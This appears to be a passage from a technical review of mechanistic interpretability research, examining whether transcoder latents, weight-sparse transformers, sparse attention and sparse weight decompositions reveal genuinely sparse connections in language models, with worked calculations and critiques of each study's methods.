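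*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared transcoders with MLPs in which only the strongest neurons stay on. It found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these copies accounted for 58 percent of latent activations in the smallest model and 83 percent in the largest.

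Most of their tests concern activations, weights and reconstruction, but one uses the Jacobian of the MLP from its input vector to its output vector. They measured how closely a transcoder's Jacobian matches the MLP's, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and the neuron copies alone both scored about 0.3, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. This measures whether latents respond to small changes in the input as the MLP does, but it doesn't count connections between latents in different layers.

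The result still matters for anyone who counts connections between latents, because if the latents don't reflect the MLP's computation, their connections may not either. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about a million latents twice, from different random seeds. Only about 22,000 latents appeared in both runs, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. If most latents change from one training run to the next, so do their connections. In two cross-layer transcoders, the latents that wrote most to later layers tended to be the least like any neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers don't match the original model's computation.

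Transcoders do better than neurons in some comparisons, however. Latents that respond to specific two-word phrases are common in transcoders, while almost no neurons in the ordinary models that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested respond mainly to one phrase. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoders better than neurons on all their measures, including the number of steps between input and output in the graph. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues chose neurons by how active they were instead of tracing their effects on the output.

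### Why every feature connects to every other

Over all inputs, the main difficulty is interference. Even latents that never act together have a virtual weight between them because their directions overlap. Two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions have a dot product with a magnitude of about 1/√*d*, so in 256 dimensions a typical pair of unrelated latents has a virtual weight of about ±0.06.

These weak connections can add up. If 100 unrelated latents are active at strength 1, their contributions to a later latent partly cancel, but the total is typically about

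$$\sqrt{100} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{256}} \approx 0.6$$

A genuine connection with a weight of 1 contributes only somewhat more than the combined noise from the small weights. Training can reduce this noise by separating the directions of features that often occur together, and a negative bias can keep a latent off despite it. But deleting all the small weights also changes the latent's total input, which the network may have adapted to.

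Olah and colleagues studied interference in small networks where they knew the correct connections. The simplest squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover each one:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

An ideal network would need 100 connections, one from each feature to itself. The matrix of virtual weights, *W*ᵀ*W*, has 10,000 entries, and its rank is at most 20 because *W* maps the 100 features into 20 dimensions. A matrix with 100 nonzero entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 100. So if the network represents all 100 features, some of the other 9,900 entries must be nonzero, even though the researchers have identified the features correctly.

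In this network, the genuine weights stand out by their size. When the researchers retrained it from a different random start, the genuine weights were large both times, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two runs. In a harder version, they put 128 features into 16 dimensions, and the correct circuit had about 205 of 16,384 possible connections. Genuine and interference weights then overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. The researchers could produce this overlap only in networks they hadn't fully trained, and they describe all these results as preliminary.

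Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. One compares each weight with its value in an ideal network that has room for every feature. The other removes the weight and checks whether the loss rises. Applying either definition to every weight in a large model takes too much computation, so they tried measures that need less, such as a connection's average contribution. These measures were better at finding the weights that matter most than at finding every genuine weight.

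Ameisen and colleagues had met the same problem in an 18-layer language model. One latent there promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights were to latents with no clear connection to games. Their remedy, TWERA, replaces each virtual weight with

$$T_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_i]}$$

where *z*ⱼ and *z*ᵢ are the activations of the earlier and the later latent. If the two are never active together, the result is zero. With this measure, many more of the top connections made sense, although some tiny virtual weights also received high scores.

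Limiting the range of inputs worked better. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues considered only latents active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the connections between them were interpretable. So a graph can be readable for a whole family of inputs, but this doesn't show that one readable graph covers everything the model does.

### One small model over all its inputs

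Turner and colleagues measured interference in a trained one-layer language model small enough to examine completely, with a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and wrote out all the direct connections between input tokens, positions, latents and output tokens. This gave 331 million virtual weights, about 82 percent of them for the four attention heads.

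The training text includes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output promotes the token "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse.

To find the weights that matter, Turner and colleagues define a weight's effectiveness as

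$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where *a* lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance is taken under the model's predicted probabilities *p*. This estimates how much the predictions would change without the weight. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the score of a single token. If that token has a probability of 0.5, the result is 0.125. If its probability is 0.001, the result is only 0.0005. A large weight that promotes an implausible token, such as the one for "utions", therefore has little effect.

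They then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. For comparison, the model's training loss was about 3.33 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms).

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing 85 percent of the weights left 50 million, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. If they were spread evenly, each latent would still have about 600 connections to output tokens. With only 1 percent of the weights left, the model predicted much worse. In Bushnaq and colleagues' edge ablations in GPT-2 small, most connections could also be removed, but dozens remained per feature.

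Turner and colleagues also estimated how many weights help the model by removing weights one at a time and measuring the average change in loss. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average. Some of these effects could be noise, but tens of percent of the weights were clearly helpful. A better method for choosing which weights to remove is therefore unlikely to make the model much sparser without removing some helpful ones.

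How sparse the model looks depends on how much of the weights' total benefit one wants to keep. Keeping 90 percent would require about 2.4 percent of the weights, or 8 million, while keeping 99 percent would require 13.6 percent, or 45 million. Most of the benefit comes from relatively few connections, but the weak ones together contribute too much to ignore. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once could do more or less damage than that sum.

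Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense when described with these features, and suspect that other features would connect more sparsely. Some of the density may come from language itself, because many different tokens can follow "IN" and listing them one by one takes a connection for each. Features for groups of tokens, such as parts of speech or languages, might replace many of these connections with a few. The transcoder also has some latents with several meanings, and the model was still improving when training stopped. This is strong evidence against one attempt at a sparse description of one small model, but a larger model or better features could give a different result.

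"All inputs" in these studies means all the text in some dataset, and averaging over it gives little weight to rare events. A connection that matters on one token in a billion would have almost no measured effectiveness, even if it produced dangerous behaviour on that token. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related concern about the neuron studies by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues. How far the findings depend on the researchers' choice of prompts matters because one reason to interpret models is to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations.

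### Trained networks compared with random ones

Dictionary training has so much freedom that it might find sparse connections in any network. To test this, Farnik and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random ones and trained autoencoders on the randomized models. They counted how many Jacobian entries between active latents exceeded various thresholds, in one layer of Pythia-410m and one of Pythia-70m.

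The trained models had sparser Jacobians than the random ones with both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs. The difference was fairly small with ordinary SAEs, but adding the Jacobian penalty reduced the number of large entries much more in the trained models than in the random ones.

This rules out the simplest sceptical explanation, that large dictionaries and a penalty on connections would produce the same result for any MLP of that size. These Jacobians are different because of something Pythia learned. Automated interpretability scores for ordinary SAEs don't pass this kind of test.

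The difference may not be entirely one of sparsity, because the thresholds are fixed and the Jacobian entries of the two networks may differ in overall scale. In a random MLP, each entry is the sum of small contributions from thousands of neurons, so the entries should roughly follow a normal distribution around zero. If its standard deviation is 0.02, 62 percent of the entries exceed 0.01 in absolute value. If it is 0.005, only 5 percent do, although the connections are spread just as evenly. Farnik and colleagues compared several norms to rule out this kind of shrinkage, but they describe doing so only when comparing Jacobian SAEs with ordinary SAEs.

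A measure that does not depend on scale would help, such as the share of the total absolute strength that comes from the strongest tenth of the entries. For a normal distribution centred on zero, this share is about 26 percent at any scale. A clearly higher share in trained models than in random ones would be better evidence that training concentrates the interactions.

The control also randomizes the weights of the whole transformer, not just the MLP, so the MLP receives different inputs and the autoencoders have different activations to reconstruct. The sparser Jacobians could therefore come from what the MLP learned, from better organized inputs, or from both. Shuffling the weights of one MLP while leaving the rest of the model intact would help separate these explanations. Filan and colleagues used shuffled weights in this way to test for modules.

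Even a difference that survived these checks wouldn't show that the trained MLP combines features in a simple way. It might have sparse connections because it mostly passes features along, which there is no reason to expect of a random MLP. Repeating the comparison without pairs of latents that respond to the same thing would show whether training also makes connections sparser where the MLP computes something new.

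## Networks trained or retrained to have few connections

If ordinary networks don't have clearly sparse interactions, researchers can train or retrain a network to have them. The result might show that the original model's dense connections were unnecessary, or only that a different model can do the same task with few connections, which would be little evidence of how the original works.

### Holding most weights at zero

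Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code with as few as one nonzero weight in a thousand. Training starts with a dense model. After each step, the method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training until it reaches the target. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because each step updates every weight before the smallest are set to zero.

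In most of these models, the residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, which the team calls channels. A neuron in a very sparse model reads from only a few channels, rather than all of them as in a dense model. The same weights are zero on every input, so the connections are sparse over all inputs and not just on each one. The neurons and channels serve as features, so there is no dictionary to train. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the absence of interference weights a big advantage of this approach.

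The main drawback is the amount of compute required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices, so the zeros save little computation. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better.

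The team couldn't scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

### Circuits about 16 times smaller

To test whether the sparse models are easier to interpret, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model must close a string with the kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

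For each task, they trained a mask that keeps or deletes each node, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. They fixed deleted nodes at their average activations. The training penalizes both task error and the number of nodes kept, and the result is the smallest circuit they could find with a task loss of 0.15. The circuit's edges are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

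These circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits from a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Deleting only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the model does rely on them.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit for closing nested lists is harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubted that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

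Counting edges favours the sparse models. The method deletes nodes rather than single edges, so every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge. If a circuit keeps 50 nodes in each of two layers, a dense model has 2,500 edges between them. A model with only 1 percent of its weights nonzero, scattered at random, has about 25. Measured by edges, the sparse circuit would be 100 times smaller, even though it has the same number of nodes.

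*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on English text, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense model on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did better than the dense one, and by a smaller margin. So the sparse models' advantage doesn't come only from counting edges, but it does depend on the task.

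Small circuits don't require sparse weights, either. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small story-writing model with dense weights but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active on each token. For 14 of 15 prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that gave the model's predicted word at least 95 percent of its usual probability. The median was 12 neurons. But each circuit explains only one prompt. On a ten-token prompt, the model's five layers have at most 400 nonzero neuron activations in total, so a small circuit is less surprising.

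### Circuits the model doesn't use

Drori also found that pruning can produce circuits that don't reflect how the sparse model works. In a deliberately nonsensical task, the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95 percent of these right, although the model had no reason to learn the rule. The task was only somewhat harder than the ordinary pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes.

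Another experiment used sentences with two names, where the last word should be "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori pruned the model on sentences where the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the other pronoun. The full model can't have been relying on that shortcut, because it was right on 81 percent of sentences where both names had the same gender, but many of the pruned circuits failed on nearly all of those sentences.

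Normalization explains part of the problem. Deleting nodes shrinks the activations, and normalization then scales up the remaining ones, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than they had in the full model. Fixing the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits. A commenter on the post suggested another cause, which is that in a large network one can choose deletions whose effects cancel to give almost any result. The commenter recommended deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unneeded nodes.

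Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training itself is at fault. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which each supposedly irrelevant node takes values from other texts instead of its average.

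### Bridges to a dense model

Even a perfectly faithful circuit from one of these models would show only that a sparse model can do the task. To learn something about an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with bridges. There is a bridge before every attention and MLP step. Its encoder *f*ᵢ translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder *g*ᵢ translates them back. One part of the loss penalizes translation errors:

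$$\sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{\text{dense}}),\,h_i^{\text{sparse}}\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{\text{sparse}}),\,h_i^{\text{dense}}\big)$$

where *h*ᵢ are the activations before step *i*, and NMSE is the mean squared error relative to the size of the target. Other parts of the loss run the first layers of one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other model. They penalize any difference between the resulting predictions and those of the dense model.

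The team then changed a channel in the sparse model that encodes the type of quotation mark, so that it indicated a single mark instead of a double one. When they used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, its probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

Bridges require the two models to correspond at every step, which is stricter than requiring similar final predictions. But the experiments show only that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a direction that the bridge can find. They don't show that the model computes this direction through a few connections, because two MLPs can produce the same output from the same input with different neurons and weights.

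The circuit for nested lists provides some evidence that sparse and dense models share a mechanism. It measures nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The sparse model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Other mechanisms could also fail on long lists, but the researchers used the circuit to find a weakness in models whose internals they hadn't examined.

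### Closing most attention connections

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed existing models instead of training new ones. An ordinary attention head gives every position it can see at least a little weight. They added a gate *A*ᵢⱼ that is either open (1) or closed (0) for each pair of positions:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

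Here *q*ᵢ, *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are the head's query, key and value vectors, *d* is the length of a key vector, and *σ* turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a set target. If the loss rises above the target, training pushes less strongly towards closing gates.

| Model | Original loss | Loss after retraining | Attention connections still open |
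|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

Draye and colleagues say the original loss is retained, but they set both targets slightly above it. OLMo's increase of 0.047 means it gives the correct next token about 5 percent less probability, as a geometric average. The percentage of open connections is also less extreme than it sounds. In a text of 512 tokens, a head can connect 131,328 pairs of positions. If the percentage refers to these pairs, OLMo's heads keep about 580 each, or roughly one per token.

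The researchers then looked for the attention connections that explain 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer on particular tasks. The retrained models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than the originals. Some of this reduction follows directly from closing the gates, so the number of attention heads needed is more informative. It fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 across the main tasks. In another test, copying a sequence of letters, the number for GPT-2 fell from 61 to 9.

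In one exception, the retrained GPT-2 needed more heads than the original to choose a year later than a given one. This happened when the researchers ranked heads by their importance over the whole task instead of on each sentence. They suspect that the retrained model uses different circuits for different examples. If so, retraining made the computation sparser on each input but not across all inputs taken together.

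Sparse attention can also help with graphs of latents, which usually don't show which heads carry a connection from one position to another. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the original GPT-2 and on the version retrained for sparse attention. In the retrained version, they needed 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 percent of a connection between two latents. But the remaining attention connections join positions rather than features, so each one still passes on a mixture of many features, and the MLPs remain dense.

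Draye and colleagues take their results to suggest that much of attention's computation is redundant. The results show that a model with the same architecture can perform nearly as well with far fewer attention connections, but not that the original model made no use of the others. GPT-2 could reorganize over 1.2 million training steps, and training changed the MLPs as well as the attention layers in both models. Adding the gates also made the models worse at first, until further training restored their performance. Closing the final set of gates in the original model, without retraining, would test more directly whether it used the other connections.

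### Can people interpret single weights?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the smallest possible connection, a single weight, over a broad sample of text. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places, such as one that returns true if the current token is "import" or "from".

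They scored a function by comparing how much the loss rose when they removed the weight everywhere with how much it rose when they restored the weight only in certain places. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the function is true reduces the rise to 0.0001, those places account for 90 percent of the effect. If restoring it only where the function is false reduces the rise to 0.0009, those places account for 10 percent. The score is the smaller of the first share and one minus the second, here 0.9. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the function is true on no more than half of all tokens.

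They tested the sparse code model of Gao and colleagues and a pair of models by Drori, one sparse and one dense, with the same architecture. They used Pythia-70m as another dense control. The strictest test required the score to hold up across ten samples of text that the language model hadn't seen.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | Pass on one new sample | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
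|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's pair of models gives the best comparison because they differ mainly in whether training forced weights to zero. Weights in sparse models more often have a large effect on the loss, which makes a description easier to check. That doesn't explain the whole difference, since the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects on the loss.

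Even so, at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in both sparse models failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a role that short functions of nearby tokens can't express. The descriptions that passed cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different input weights handled numbers with one, two or three digits.

This experiment shows that sparse training makes individual connections easier to describe, but not that the dense models had connections they didn't need. A dense model might have a few meaningful interactions between features, each spread over many weights, and testing each weight separately would miss them.

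### Writing a dense matrix as two sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried to get sparse connections from a trained model without retraining it. They approximate a weight matrix *W* by a product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB, \qquad \text{minimize } \mathbb{E}_h\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \ \text{ with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

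where *h* is an input to the matrix. Each column of *A*, with the matching row of *B*, forms a unit that reads from some input coordinates and writes to some output coordinates. Researchers can then rank and remove these units in the same way as neurons or latents.

The team first replaced one MLP matrix at a time, in models from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B, and compared the method with transcoders and with a version of the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues. When the replacements predicted text equally well, circuits built from the sparse units needed fewer connections, and fitting the units took less than 1 percent as much data.

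These units are sparse only by comparison with dense ones. One of the GPT-2 experiments used about 767 units for each MLP output matrix, which has 2.36 million entries. If the sparse matrices together have half that many nonzero entries, as in the team's main comparison, the average unit has about 1,500 connections, compared with 3,840 for a fully dense unit. As a control, Yan and colleagues split the matrix exactly into dense units, and the circuits built from them needed more connections. This confirms that sparsity reduces the count, though that was likely because the method counts every nonzero entry.

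Replacing a single matrix comes closer to describing the original model than retraining does, because the rest of the model stays the same. But it doesn't show that the original connections were unnecessary, because the product of two sparse matrices can be dense. For example, a unit with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has only 2,000 connections, but it links all one million pairs of inputs and outputs. The method can therefore find a shorter description of a dense matrix without removing any dependence of its outputs on its inputs.

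Replacing every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small was harder, because the errors built up. Retraining the nonzero entries lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but needed 2.9 billion tokens instead of about 21 million. Both models had about a third as many nonzero weights as GPT-2 small, so this comparison didn't test the method against the much sparser models of Gao and colleagues. The retrained model also may no longer compute its answers the way GPT-2 did, which is the same limitation that sparse attention has.

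### Why the same loss doesn't mean the same mechanism

Suppose that two features, *a* and *b*, are equal on every training input, and a neuron computes

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

One can remove the connection from *b* and retrain the weight on *a* to 1. The neuron's output stays the same on every training input, so the loss doesn't change. The connection was unnecessary for the loss, but the original network did use it. If an unusual input makes *a* equal to 1 and *b* equal to 0, the original neuron gives 0.5 and the retrained one gives 1. In their theorem on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues also remove connections by changing weights in ways that leave the loss unchanged.

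Korznikov and colleagues made the reverse change in a real MLP by training a smaller dense MLP to imitate one from their model with few active neurons. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed the roles of about 150 of the original neurons, so two networks can behave in much the same way with very different neurons.

Retraining changes a network even if no connections are removed. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned 70 or 90 percent of the weights in an image classifier, retrained it to recover accuracy, and gave a dense copy the same retraining for comparison. At 70 percent sparsity, retraining alone had at least as large an effect as pruning in 10 of 14 comparisons of neurons, autoencoder features and attribution maps. Draye and colleagues compared their sparse models only with the originals, so some of the changes they found could have come from the extra training.

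Pruning didn't make Zhang's circuits simpler, either. The circuit for recognizing one class of image used 15.0 percent of the nodes in the original model and 15.8 percent in the retrained model with 70 percent of its weights removed. The pruned circuits had about a third as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Zhang suggests that a network can organize its computation around sparsity if it is trained under that constraint, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that already exists. That would explain why Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits and Zhang didn't.

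Benchmarks can miss such changes. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) warns that pruning alters a model's activations, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the original activations may stop working properly even if tests of the language model show no problem. Average loss can also hide changes in rare behaviour.

Stronger evidence would come from removing the connections without retraining and checking the predictions on unusual inputs as well as ordinary text. For a retrained model, one could make the same internal change in the original and retrained versions, such as replacing one name with another, and check whether they respond the same way.
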